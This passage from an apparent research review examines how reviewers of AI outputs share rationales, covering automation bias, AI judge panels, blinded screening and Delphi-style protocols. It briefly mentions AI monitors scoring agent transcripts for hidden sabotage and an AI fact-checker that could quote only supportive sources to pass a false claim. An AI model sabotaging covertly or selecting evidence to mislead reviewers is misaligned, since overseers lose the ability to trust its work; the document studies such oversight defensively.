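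The note may also come from the system under review, or from a closely related model that makes the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of two AI judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. A near-copy of a model is therefore likely to miss some of the same errors when it checks that model's work.

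### Researching a question after seeing the AI's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well people judge an AI's answers when they know it is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They first answered alone and said how likely their answer was to be right. They then questioned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, and answered again. Half of them read the model's written arguments for both options before questioning it. When asked directly, the model answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly.

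Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% of the time afterwards. They would have done slightly better by copying the model, which was right 75% of the time. Reading both arguments did not significantly change overall accuracy, but it made people move less towards the model's answer. In an exploratory analysis, it also made them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong.

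Each of the 192 participants answered one such question, and 72 (38%) got it right, which is worse than guessing. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants caught it contradicting itself, worked out the answer from its replies, or both. With a more consistent model, participants would have fewer such chances to find the right answer.

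Participants in this procedure judged privately before seeing any reasons, but that did little to protect them from being swayed. Their initial accuracy was 55%, so they had little knowledge of their own to rely on. A private first verdict is more useful from someone who knows the subject.

The second experiment gave people more time and access to outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each one, they estimated the probability of each option, read a written answer by GPT-4, and revised their estimates. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had suggested they look into. Another ten people, recruited separately, did the research without any AI help.

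| | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer | 74% | 4 points |
| GPT-4's answer and suggested questions | 73% | 6 points |
| No AI help | 73% | 12 points |

GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so 20 minutes of checking did not improve on them on average. The checking also raised participants' confidence in the AI's wrong answers, though by less than it raised their confidence in the right ones. In the conference version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) quote participants who had grown more confident because they found nothing against the AI. One reported "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". When a beginner spends 20 minutes on a question about surgery and finds no objection, that is weak evidence that none exists.

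Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias. That is plausible, but the questions were hard, and people who had never seen the AI's answer might have found the same misleading web pages and reached the same wrong conclusion. An experimenter could test this by randomly assigning some people to do their research before they see the AI's answer.

The ten people without AI help come closest to that comparison. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly all of the 106. The group is tiny, but the contrast suggests that seeing the same answer makes people's scores more alike, lowering the best as well as raising the worst.

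The spread in the first row of the table supports the same conclusion. If everyone had a 74% chance of being right on every question, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about six points over 48 questions. The actual figure was four, so participants must have tended to get the same questions right and the same ones wrong. This could be because some questions were easier for everyone or because participants all deferred to the same AI, and in either case a majority vote among them would add little.

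GPT-4's suggested questions did not help, and among the first 67 participants, those who received them did slightly worse. For the twelve questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Among the remaining 39 participants, who earned $15 for almost every correct answer, the suggestions did no measurable harm, but research still raised confidence in wrong answers. An AI that has made a mistake is a poor source of advice on where to look, because it may be unable to find the mistake itself.

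Earlier results were more encouraging. Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people working with a chatbot beat both the chatbot alone and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on general-knowledge questions, participants who answered correctly had sent fewer messages than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 compared with 5.6). They suggest that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. The pattern could also arise because harder questions take more messages and people get them wrong more often. But if Recchia and colleagues are right, the teams did well by combining two sources of knowledge, without having to judge the AI's reasons. This advantage shrinks as models learn more of what their overseers know.

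GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old, and current models would answer many more of these questions correctly. People who defer to current models would therefore score higher without being better at catching the remaining errors. Recchia and colleagues caution that the bias may be weaker with expert judges or with stronger methods, such as multi-turn debate.

An organiser can hide an AI reviewer's note from the panel, but the panel has to see the answer it is judging. Reviewers could work out their own answer to a short question before reading the AI's, but doing this for a twelve-page technical answer could take days.

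### Evidence without a verdict

The Google DeepMind fact-checking study tested which parts of an AI's work people should see. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. It judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters.

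The AI fact-checker ran 50 times on each sentence, and the share of runs that agreed was used as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where this share was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Letting people decide those sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The people and the AI exchanged no reasons, and the gain came entirely from their tendency to fail on different sentences.

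Jain and colleagues then asked whether the AI could still help people with those 280 sentences. Separate groups, averaging 72 raters each, saw different parts of its work. The table shows how often individual raters were right.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
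| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Search results with quotations were the only kind of help that significantly improved accuracy overall, from 69.3% to 73.3%. They helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped even more when the AI was right, but the harm when it was wrong cancelled this out.

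Raters also relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict with a confidence score. Seeing the verdict alone did no statistically detectable harm. Another group read two rationales arguing for opposite verdicts, much like a one-round debate. They did not rely too much on the AI but did not become more accurate either. Together, the two rationales were about twice as long as any other kind of help, so many raters may have skipped them.

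Quotations work like the added facts in RAND's experiments, because they give people something to assess for themselves. But the AI chose which quotations to show, so they are not neutral. This fact-checker aimed to be accurate, but one that aimed to get a false sentence accepted could quote only the sources that seemed to support it. The reviewer would then need to search independently to notice what was missing.

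In a further test, people saw the AI's quotations while voting on the low-confidence sentences, and the AI decided the rest. This combination was right 91.3% of the time. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because this test was open to people who had taken part before.

Raters improved with practice. When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, unassisted individuals judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. The quotations no longer helped raters on the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made raters significantly less accurate. An organiser who finds a form of AI help that works for new reviewers should therefore test it again once those reviewers have some experience.

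### When annotators see the AI's label first

Quotations are less useful when an item has no correct answer. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied this kind of task with 410 annotators in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* Most read quotations from community conversations about health and vaccines in New York and chose which themes applied to each. Some worked unaided, while others saw themes suggested by a language model, either in a list or already highlighted on the answer form.

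Annotators who saw suggestions often adopted them, and the overall distribution of labels changed significantly. In the New York task, they also felt more confident. They took 66 to 91 seconds per quotation, compared with 54 for those who worked alone, though some of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were. They failed simple checks of their understanding about as often as everyone else, so they had not obviously stopped paying attention.

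Some annotators in the experiment saw a list headed "Suggested tags", while others saw "Suggested tags from AI". The two groups rated the suggestions as about equally helpful. Labelling a rationale as AI-written may therefore do little to make people more sceptical of it, although nobody in the experiment received suggestions from a named person.

When a developer uses labels like these to grade a model, the model looks better than it is. Suppose a model agrees with 70% of independent labels. If annotators see its suggestions first and adopt half of those they would otherwise have disagreed with, agreement rises to 85% without any change in the model. Schroeder and colleagues found that measured performance rose significantly when models were graded against AI-assisted labels.

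Some projects prevent this by showing people the AI's work only after they have judged for themselves. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators inferred facts about speakers from short texts before seeing a model's labels. The model detected some clues that people had missed, such as the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggests the speaker is vegetarian. Because the annotators had judged first, the researchers could see what the model had added.

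In *DOCUEVAL*, Zhang, Lu and Zhu (2025) build the same order into software for reviewing documents such as research papers and grant proposals. Reviewers must finish their own evaluation before the software shows them the AI's. It then places the two side by side, highlights the differences, and shows the passages and guidelines behind each of the AI's judgements. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the software on one research paper but did not test whether this order leads to better reviews.

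### AI judges that exchange reasons

An organiser might avoid the problem of human deference by having several AI judges exchange reasons instead. AI judges are cheap enough to run on every output, but adding more of them does not add much independent evidence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that shared errors made ten AI judges worth only about 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that its panel was worth little more than two independent judges, and that judges beyond the fifth added almost nothing. The judges in these studies voted separately. Exchanging reasons could help them correct some errors, as it sometimes does for people.

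In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) adapted the Buenos Aires experiment for groups of three small models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model first answered alone. The three then exchanged messages of about seven words for up to ten rounds and tried to agree. In three of the four tasks, each model then answered again in private.

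The first task was to estimate the number of plastic discs in a photographed jar. The average of a group's three initial estimates was typically off by a factor of about 2.8, while the estimate the group agreed on was typically off by a factor of about 2.5. Individual models' error fell from a factor of 3.0 to 2.5.

This study also had a condition that many experiments on people lack, in which each model saw the other two models' estimates and revised its own without any discussion. The revised estimates were better than the first ones, and estimates made after discussion were better still. The added benefit of discussion seems to have come from the messages different models exchanged. Models in a discussion also had many more chances to reconsider, but groups of three copies of the same model had just as many and did not measurably improve.

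The other tasks were closer to oversight. The models rated 100 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, which had rejected half of them. The ratings they agreed on matched the conference's decisions better than the averages of their first ratings did. The models also read records of an AI agent doing office work, looking for signs that it was secretly pursuing a harmful goal. Discussion made their suspicion scores more accurate for 19 of the 25 records that contained sabotage. There was little sign that it did so by making the models more suspicious of every record, since the highest average score on the 25 harmless records was 2.7 out of 10 before discussion and 2.8 after it.

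In the last task, the models forecast 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup before the matches took place. Discussion improved the combined forecast for 31 of them. After discussion, the forecasts were about as accurate as betting market odds, even though the models had no current information about the teams.

On three of the four tasks, however, the best single model beat the mixed groups. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which model would be best. Google's model was the best at counting discs and forecasting football, but the worst at rating papers and spotting sabotage. An organiser with enough items with known answers could find the best model for a given task and may not need a discussion.

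*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) used larger models and a simpler exchange. Groups of three models forecast the answers to 202 yes/no questions about subjects such as politics and economics. Each model then read all three forecasts and the reasons for them, and could revise its own. Each group's score was the log loss of its median forecast, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better.

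| Group | Log loss before | Log loss after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

The one significant improvement is small, equivalent to raising the probability given to the true outcome from about 60.6% to 61.8%. It would not be significant after a standard correction for running four tests. The models saw each other's numbers and reasons together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

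Schneider and Schramm had expected models with different information to gain more, because there would be more to share, but the gain was about the same. However, the information provided did not significantly improve the models' forecasts in the first place, so there was little of value to pool.

### When does mixing different models help?

Both of these studies suggest that copies of one model gain nothing from each other's reasons, and Carro and colleagues' AI panels also gained from discussion only when they were diverse. *Reasoning Jury*, by Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) at Amazon, found otherwise. Their AI judges looked for faulty steps in long solutions to mathematics problems. Each judge first listed errors independently, giving the step, an explanation and supporting evidence for each. The judges then debated the lists, with a moderator that could see the discussion but not the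 solution.

The score combined the share of faulty steps that a panel flagged, a, with the share of sound steps that it correctly left alone, b:

score = 2ab / (a + b)

One panel of five small and medium-sized models flagged 77% of faulty steps and accepted 85% of sound ones, for a combined score of about 81. Its best member scored 65 alone. But a panel of three copies of a single model, gpt-oss-120b, did at least as well, scoring 82 compared with 69 for its best copy alone.

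The nature of the task probably explains why. Finding errors in a long solution is partly luck, and copies of one model can find different errors on different runs. If each run has an independent 40% chance of finding a particular error, there is a 78% chance that at least one of three runs will find it. When copies counting discs misjudge a photograph in the same way, they have no such discovery to share.

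Extra copies of a model can catch errors that one copy misses by chance, but not errors that the model always misses. If a model never checks whether a theorem's conditions hold, a hundred copies will all accept a proof that misapplies the theorem. A different model, such as one from another company, might catch the error, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the model family did not eliminate shared errors.

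Most of the gain in *Reasoning Jury* also came from the judges' separate searches for errors, before any discussion. Wang and colleagues tried accepting every error that any judge had listed. Discussion beat this rule in four of six panels and lost to it in the other two. When one model instead read all the lists and produced a final version, it scored only 0.4 to 1.5 points below discussion in the four main panels.

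A majority vote did much worse, catching 38% to 63% of faulty steps, because judges rarely flagged exactly the same step. When only one judge has found an error, like the misapplied theorem on page nine, someone needs to check it instead of putting it to a vote.

### Can AI panels stand in for human ones?

These experiments show that exchanging reasons can help some AI panels, but models respond to each other differently than people do. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' models agreed in all but three of 1,244 discussions. When the sabotage judges gave their scores again in private, they repeated the agreed score in 417 of 447 cases. In the experiments by Bolger and by Carro, people changed only about one answer in ten. Both good and bad arguments can therefore spread much faster through an AI panel than through a human one.

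The Buenos Aires groups beat simple averaging only when the researchers combined several of them, whereas individual AI groups improved on their own averages. An organiser with a single human panel can't count on the same gain.

Models also reliably do some things that people may not. In *Reasoning Jury*, each judge reread the problem and the whole solution before every contribution. Schneider and Schramm told their models to compare and criticise all three rationales before answering again. A person who has already spent two hours on a long answer may read a colleague's note but skip the rereading and comparison. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) warns that similar biases in people and models are not evidence of the same underlying process, so a remedy that works on one may fail on the other.

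An AI panel could still replace a human one if its verdicts were good enough, whether or not it worked in the same way. The organiser would have to test this on items with known answers, because AI judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people and three AI judges rated legal reasoning about human rights cases. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the AI judges scored 0.41 for agreement on how comprehensive the reasoning was, and the people scored 0.09. Yet each AI judge's ratings correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the people's average. This doesn't prove that the AI judges were wrong, because the people disagreed too much for their average to be a reliable standard. But an organiser who chose the panel with the highest agreement would have picked the AI judges without knowing whether they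 were right.

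## How should an oversight pipeline share rationales?

No study has tested a complete procedure for sharing rationales among people who review AI outputs. The nearest tested procedure comes from research on whether published scientific findings hold up when studies are repeated. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) asked five groups of five people, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers in psychology, to judge 25 such findings. They used the IDEA protocol, a variant of the Delphi method whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each person privately estimated the probability that a repeat would succeed and typed their reasons. The group then saw everyone's estimates and reasons without names, talked for about 15 minutes, and gave second estimates in private, which the researchers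 averaged.

Between the two rounds, 254 estimates moved towards the right answer, 121 moved away from it and 250 stayed the same. The group averages were on the right side of 50% for 21 of the 25 findings. However, the study had no comparison group that reconsidered its estimates without an exchange, so some of the gain may have come from reconsidering alone.

A panel reviewing AI outputs could keep this outline but change the riskier parts, such as the step where everyone sees the others' estimates. The table shows a possible procedure and how well the evidence supports each step.

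| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Each reviewer privately records a verdict, a confidence rating and the passage at fault | Experiments support the private verdict; naming the passage is an inference |
| Software locks this record | Pathology trials and breast screening data |
| The organiser selects disputed and high-stakes items, plus a random sample of unanimous ones | Screening practice supports selecting disputes; the rest is inference |
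| Reviewers read unsigned reasons without a vote count | Experiments show that majorities sway people; better accuracy is an inference |
| Reviewers revise in private | Delphi and IDEA studies |
| A fixed rule combines the verdicts without forcing agreement | Experiments with AI panels; for human panels, mostly inference |
| The organiser keeps both rounds and any dissent | Inference |

### Recording and locking the first verdict

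A reviewer who fails the twelve-page answer might write: "The theorem cited in the second paragraph of page nine requires a bounded domain, but this domain is the whole plane." Reviewers who pass it should list what they checked. The form has to require these details, because people often skip optional ones. In the replication study, participants explained their main estimate 84% of the time in the first round but only 60% in the second, and wrote about 26 words on average. Participants who gave a wider range of reasons were also more accurate, though this may be because careful people tend both to give more varied reasons and to make better estimates.

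Reviewers should also rate their confidence at this stage, before discussion can inflate it. However, high confidence doesn't guarantee accuracy. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, people who rated their confidence at 85 or more after reading a debate were right only 75% of the time.

The software should then lock the record before showing the reviewer anything from colleagues. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, used records of 1.1 million women in England to study what happens when reviewers can see a colleague's opinion before giving their own. Two readers examined each woman's mammograms and decided whether to recall her for more tests. If they disagreed, a third reader or a small group decided. For about a third of the women, the software hid the first reader's opinion from the second and showed only the word "Entered".

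When the first reader wanted to recall a woman after her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that opinion and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, hiding the opinion made almost no difference. Some second readers therefore seem to have copied the first reader's decision to recall, and when both readers agreed, the recall could go ahead without the third opinion that a disagreement would have triggered.

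At screening centres where the software hid the first reader's opinion from the second reader, 22.1% of recalled women had cancer, compared with 20.6% at other centres. Both groups of centres found cancer at about the same rate. But first readers also recalled fewer women at the centres that hid their opinions, even though the hiding could not have influenced them, so part of the difference must come from the centres themselves.

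A lock also has to be one that reviewers can't turn off themselves. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, British reporting systems let second readers unblind themselves. A reviewer who finds a page tedious may be tempted to do the same.

### Choosing items and showing the reasons

Exchanging reasons is most useful on disputed items, because at least one reviewer has probably noticed or misread something. Breast screening shows why a second stage is useful. In a Dutch programme described in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, adding an independent second reader raised the number of cancers found from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screens, but also the recall rate from 3.0% to 3.6%. Arbitration can remove many of the extra false alarms, and *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*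 reports that it does so with little loss of detection.

An organiser should compare the passages reviewers cite as well as their verdicts. If two reviewers fail an answer, one because of page three and the other because of page nine, they agree on the verdict but not on what is wrong, and both could be mistaken. Reviewers should also exchange reasons when an error would have serious consequences, even if they agree.

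Reviewers who all passed an output have no objections to exchange, but they can compare what they checked. If they all read the argument closely but none opened a paper it cites, their agreement doesn't show that the citation is accurate. A specialist should also check a random sample of unanimously passed outputs from scratch, because discussion can't reveal a blind spot that all the reviewers share. The sample lets the organiser estimate how often unanimous approvals are wrong.

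For each selected item, reviewers then read their colleagues' reasons without names, verdicts or a vote count. If four reviewers object to the same footnote, the organiser should merge their notes into one so that readers can't tell how many people objected. This hides some evidence, because a flaw is more likely to be real when several people find it independently. The organiser can keep the count and use it when combining the verdicts.

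The pipeline should vary the order of the notes between reviewers so that the same note doesn't always come first. Carro and colleagues took a similar precaution with their AI panels by reversing the order of the judges' arguments in the second round. For each note, the reviewer should say whether the claim is correct and what they opened to check it, then give a revised verdict in private. Reviewers should be free to withdraw their own objections.

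The organiser should choose the rule for combining verdicts before seeing any of them. Forcing a panel to agree can suppress a correct minority opinion, as seems to have happened in Carro and colleagues' AI panels. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* recommends the IDEA protocol for scientific journals, partly so that an editor's decision openly combines diverse opinions. An AI developer could similarly attach any remaining objection to the final verdict. If a user later finds an error that one reviewer had reported, the developer can see why the others rejected the report.

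### When does sharing catch more flaws?

Suppose five reviewers check 1,000 AI outputs, of which 100 contain a serious flaw. Each reviewer finds a flaw 40% of the time and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound outputs, and their errors are independent. If each reviewer objects with probability p, the chance that at least three of the five object is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

With p = 0.4, the chance that at least three of the five reviewers flag an output is 31.7%, so a majority vote catches about 32 of the 100 flaws. With p = 0.1, the chance is 0.86%, which gives about 8 false alarms on the 900 sound outputs. The majority catches fewer flaws than a single reviewer, who would find 40, because most reviewers miss any given flaw. The chance that at least one of the five finds a given flaw is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, so the vote discards about 60 flaws that somebody had found.

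Now suppose the reviewers read each other's objections before the final vote. Nobody withdraws an objection, and each reviewer who had not objected accepts the colleagues' claim with probability a. If one person objected at first, at least two of the other four have to accept the claim for the panel to fail the output. If two objected, at least one of the other three has to accept it. The chance that the panel fails the output is

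P₁[1 − (1 − a)⁴ − 4a(1 − a)³] + P₂[1 − (1 − a)³] + P₃

P₁ is the chance that exactly one reviewer objects at first, P₂ the chance that exactly two do, and P₃ the chance that three or more do. For flawed outputs, these are 0.259, 0.346 and 0.317. If reviewers accept true claims 90% of the time, the two bracketed terms are 0.996 and 0.999, and the panel catches 92 flaws.

On a five-person panel that decides by majority, the chances that one, two, or at least three reviewers initially flag a sound output by mistake are 0.328, 0.073 and 0.009. If the other reviewers accept false claims 30% of the time, one mistaken flag grows into a majority with probability 0.348, and two do so with probability 0.657. The panel then wrongly fails 17.1% of the 900 sound outputs, or 154. If reviewers accept only 5% of false claims, those probabilities fall to 0.014 and 0.143, and the panel wrongly fails 21 sound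 outputs.

| Procedure | Flaws caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes, majority decides | 32 | 8 |
| Separate votes, one objection is enough | 92 | 369 |
| Exchange; reviewers accept 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones | 92 | 154 |
| Exchange; reviewers accept 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones | 92 | 21 |
| Exchange; reviewers accept 10% of all claims | 42 | 41 |

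Sharing rationales helps when reviewers can easily reject wrong claims. If a missed flaw is as bad as a false alarm, sharing in this example does more harm than good once reviewers accept more than about 15% of false claims. If a missed flaw is three times as bad, the limit is about 35%. The last row describes reviewers who can't tell true claims from false ones and who change their minds roughly as rarely as the forecasters in the simulated groups. When these reviewers share rationales, they catch ten more flaws but raise 33 more false alarms.

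An organiser can reduce how often overseers accept false claims by requiring each objection to cite a passage and a source, because a bare remark such as "The approach seems unsound" is much harder to check.

The second row of the table helps to explain a result from software engineering. *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?* (Johnson and Tjahjono, 1998) compared software reviews with and without meetings in an experiment with 24 groups of three. Reviews with meetings took more effort and did not find significantly more defects, but they produced fewer false positives. If a team already keeps every defect that any member reports, an exchange can add few new ones, and its main use is to remove mistaken reports. A panel that decides by majority vote can gain much more from an exchange, because it would otherwise discard defects that only one member reported.

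The example assumes that the reviewers find flaws independently, which is optimistic. If 40 of the flaws were obvious to everyone and the other 60 were invisible to all five reviewers, each reviewer would still find 40%, but the panel would catch 40 flaws with or without an exchange. Real panels will usually fall between these two cases. The example also assumes that nobody withdraws an objection. Reviewers who realise that they misread a source would reduce the false alarms by withdrawing theirs, but a reviewer who gives way to colleagues might withdraw a correct objection.

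### Different procedures for different items

Reviewers who find a flaw that others can check should share the passage, the claim and the source. A confirmed claim should settle the matter, even if only one reviewer found the flaw. When reviewers still disagree after checking, the organiser should ask a specialist instead of counting votes.

An uncertain estimate, such as the chance that a model would help with a serious cyberattack, needs a different final step because no single reason settles it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the IDEA protocol for such estimates. Experts first study the whole risk model alone, then estimate each quantity in it and write a rationale. The organisers focus the discussion on the quantities the experts disagree about most. The experts then estimate again, and the organisers combine the second estimates.

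Wintle and colleagues also asked each person for lower and upper bounds before their best estimate, to reduce overconfidence. An expert who puts the risk at 5% but considers anything from 1% to 30% plausible tells the organiser more than one who writes only "5%". To limit the median's influence on revisions, the organiser should share the reasons and any new evidence but withhold the group's figures until everyone has revised. With enough experts, separate panels would better show how uncertain the combined estimate is.

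There is modest evidence that exchange improves such estimates. Wintle and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. Participants' first-round scores ranged from 0.127 to 0.251, and the average fell by 0.03 after the exchange.

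Annotators need to share the least when they make value judgements. If a developer wants to measure how opinions differ, annotators should share only facts about the item. If the developer wants them to apply a fixed policy, they can also share reasons about what the policy says.

### How many rationales can people read?

Belton, Wright and colleagues (2021), in *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, measured workload in the simulated forecasting groups described earlier, where participants read up to 18 rationales per question. Participants rated their workload at about 53 out of 100, similar to typical ratings for computer tasks, and the ratings did not rise detectably with group size. Belton and colleagues found no evidence that groups of up to 19 overloaded or discouraged people.

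However, people in the larger groups showed signs of skimming. When the rationales were varied, people in groups of 13 spent an average of 58 minutes on the whole task, while those in groups of 19 spent only 47 minutes despite having more to read. Interest and enjoyment also peaked in groups of 13. The times varied a lot between people, so the pattern is uncertain.

These results probably overstate how much a reviewer can absorb. The larger groups saw repeated rationales, so someone who read 18 saw at most six different ones, each a short comment on the news. Checking six technical objections against sources could take hours. The study also measured effort and engagement rather than whether people used the rationales well. An organiser might start technical reviews with five or six distinct claims per item, but should test this number because it is a guess.

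Overloading people can also distort a panel's final verdict if it makes them drop out. Belton and colleagues cite research suggesting that when many people drop out of a Delphi study, those with dissenting views are more likely to leave. The remaining panel will then seem to have reached agreement.

### Can an AI summarise the notes?

A panel of fifty may produce too many notes for anyone to read, but a language model can condense them in seconds. Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, tried a related use of AI at Google. Gemini 2.5 Pro summarised published evidence and answered the same questionnaires as small panels of experts. A human facilitator used the model's answers as a benchmark, particularly where the experts disagreed.

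In one test, six sleep specialists and Gemini rated 20 statements about treating insomnia, and Gemini took the same side as most of the specialists on 19. The exception concerned a newer class of sleeping drug, which Gemini endorsed without qualification, while the specialists had mixed views and worried about limits on prescribing and the lack of long-term data. Unlike the specialists, Gemini also gave no reasons based on experience or practical constraints. In a later test on endurance training, it chose "neutral" or "unsure" much less often than the experts did.

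No panel in Speed and Metwally's study worked without the AI, so the study can't support their claim that it helped panels cover the relevant reasons faster. They measured agreement with experts instead of accuracy. They also give two figures for how often Gemini matched earlier expert panels, 95% of 40 statements in one place and 84% of 32 in another. One facilitator prompted the AI, classified everyone's reasons and ruled on unclear cases, so that person's mistakes could have affected every result.

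Gemini did not summarise the experts' notes in the study, but a summary of them could have similar gaps. It might keep an objection that cites a paper, drop one that comes from long experience, and turn "this may fail" into "this fails". *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summarising public opinions about ten social and policy questions. The models tended to under-represent minority views, and the order of the opinions affected the summaries. Ratings of the summaries by general-purpose AI judges correlated only weakly with human ratings (below 0.4), so a second model might not detect what the first had left out.

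An organiser could instead show a small selection of the original notes. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares ways to make this selection and warns that choosing the most widely supported comments can erase minority voices. One safeguard it examines is justified representation. Under this rule, if n people take part and the organiser shows k comments, any group of at least n/k people who all approve of the same comment must include someone who approves of a comment shown.

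Proportional selection protects sizeable minorities but not lone reviewers. With 50 reviewers and five notes, its guarantee covers only groups of ten or more, so it could leave out the only reviewer who noticed a problem on page nine. It suits value judgements, where the number of people who hold a view matters. For checkable flaws, the panel needs to see every distinct claim, however few people made it.

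An AI can still help by sorting notes by passage and grouping duplicates. Each group should link to the original notes, and a person should confirm that no claim has disappeared. If there are still too many claims, the organiser can divide them among the reviewers, with at least two checking each claim. This proposal is an inference from the studies' findings, and nobody has tested it on an oversight panel.

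### What does an exchange cost?

Limiting the exchange to disputed outputs saves less time than it might seem. In the example with 1,000 outputs, the reviewers disagree about 460 of them, mostly because someone has raised a false alarm. If every reviewer who had not objected reads the objections, that makes about 1,650 readings, or about 138 hours at five minutes each. Five-sixths of that time is spent on sound outputs.

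How much the exchange adds to the total review time depends on how long the first reviews take. If each takes half an hour, the 5,000 first reviews take 2,500 hours, and the exchange adds less than 6%. If each takes a minute, they take 83 hours, and the exchange takes longer than the reviews. For quick labels, the organiser would do better to collect more independent votes or clarify the guidelines.

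Discussing an output takes longer than reading notes about it. Wintle and colleagues allowed about half an hour per finding, half of it for discussion. If five people discussed each of the 460 disputed outputs for 15 minutes, it would take 575 person-hours, about four times as long as reading the notes. Discussion is therefore best for the few outputs on which people still seriously disagree after reading the notes.

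It takes less work to have one other person check every objection. Suppose this checker also accepts 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones, and fails an output whenever they accept a claim. At five minutes per output, checking takes about 38 hours. The checker catches 83 flaws and raises 18 false alarms, compared with 92 and 21 for the full exchange. If the checker accepts 30% of false claims, they raise 111 false alarms, fewer than the 154 the panel would raise.

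For many organisations, a single checker may be the better choice, particularly if that person is a specialist who makes fewer mistakes than the reviewers. Using a single checker also keeps the five original verdicts independent. But the result then depends on one person's judgement, so the organiser should have a second person check some of the rejected objections.

### A trial that an organisation could run

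The example shows that the value of sharing depends on how often reviewers accept true and false claims. An organisation can measure both by planting flaws in some outputs and running a randomised trial. In every group, reviewers would first record and lock a private verdict. They would then reconsider it under one of three conditions:

- No exchange: reviewers look at the output again for the same length of time, without seeing anyone's notes.
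- Reasons only: reviewers read unsigned notes with no vote count.
- Reasons plus votes: reviewers read the same notes and see how many colleagues passed or failed the output.

Comparing the first two conditions would show whether the reasons add anything to a second look, and comparing the last two would show what effect the vote count has.

The organiser could begin with simulated panels like those in the forecasting experiment. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2020), in *The Simulated Group Response Paradigm*, point out that experimenters can also write the responses themselves. Writing the notes lets the organiser control which ones are false and show the same notes to many people. Some outputs should have a true note about a planted flaw, some an equally well-written false note, and some a second flaw that no note mentions. Participants should know in advance that notes may be wrong, as in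 ordinary work.

If simulated panels show a benefit, the organiser should repeat the trial with real panels, assigning each panel to one of the three conditions and counting it as a single observation. This requires more people than the simulated trial, in which 200 independent readings of false notes would be enough to estimate an acceptance rate of 10% to within about four percentage points.

The main measure should be the total cost of the panel's errors:

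cost = c × missed flaws + false alarms

Before the trial begins, the organiser chooses c, which sets how heavily a missed flaw counts relative to a false alarm. The weighted error is c times the missed flaws, plus the false alarms. With c = 3, separate majority votes in the example have a weighted error of 3 × 68 + 8 = 212. The exchange has a weighted error of 45 if reviewers accept 5% of false claims and 178 if they accept 30%. If they accept 10% of all claims, true or false, it is 215, which is no improvement on separate votes.

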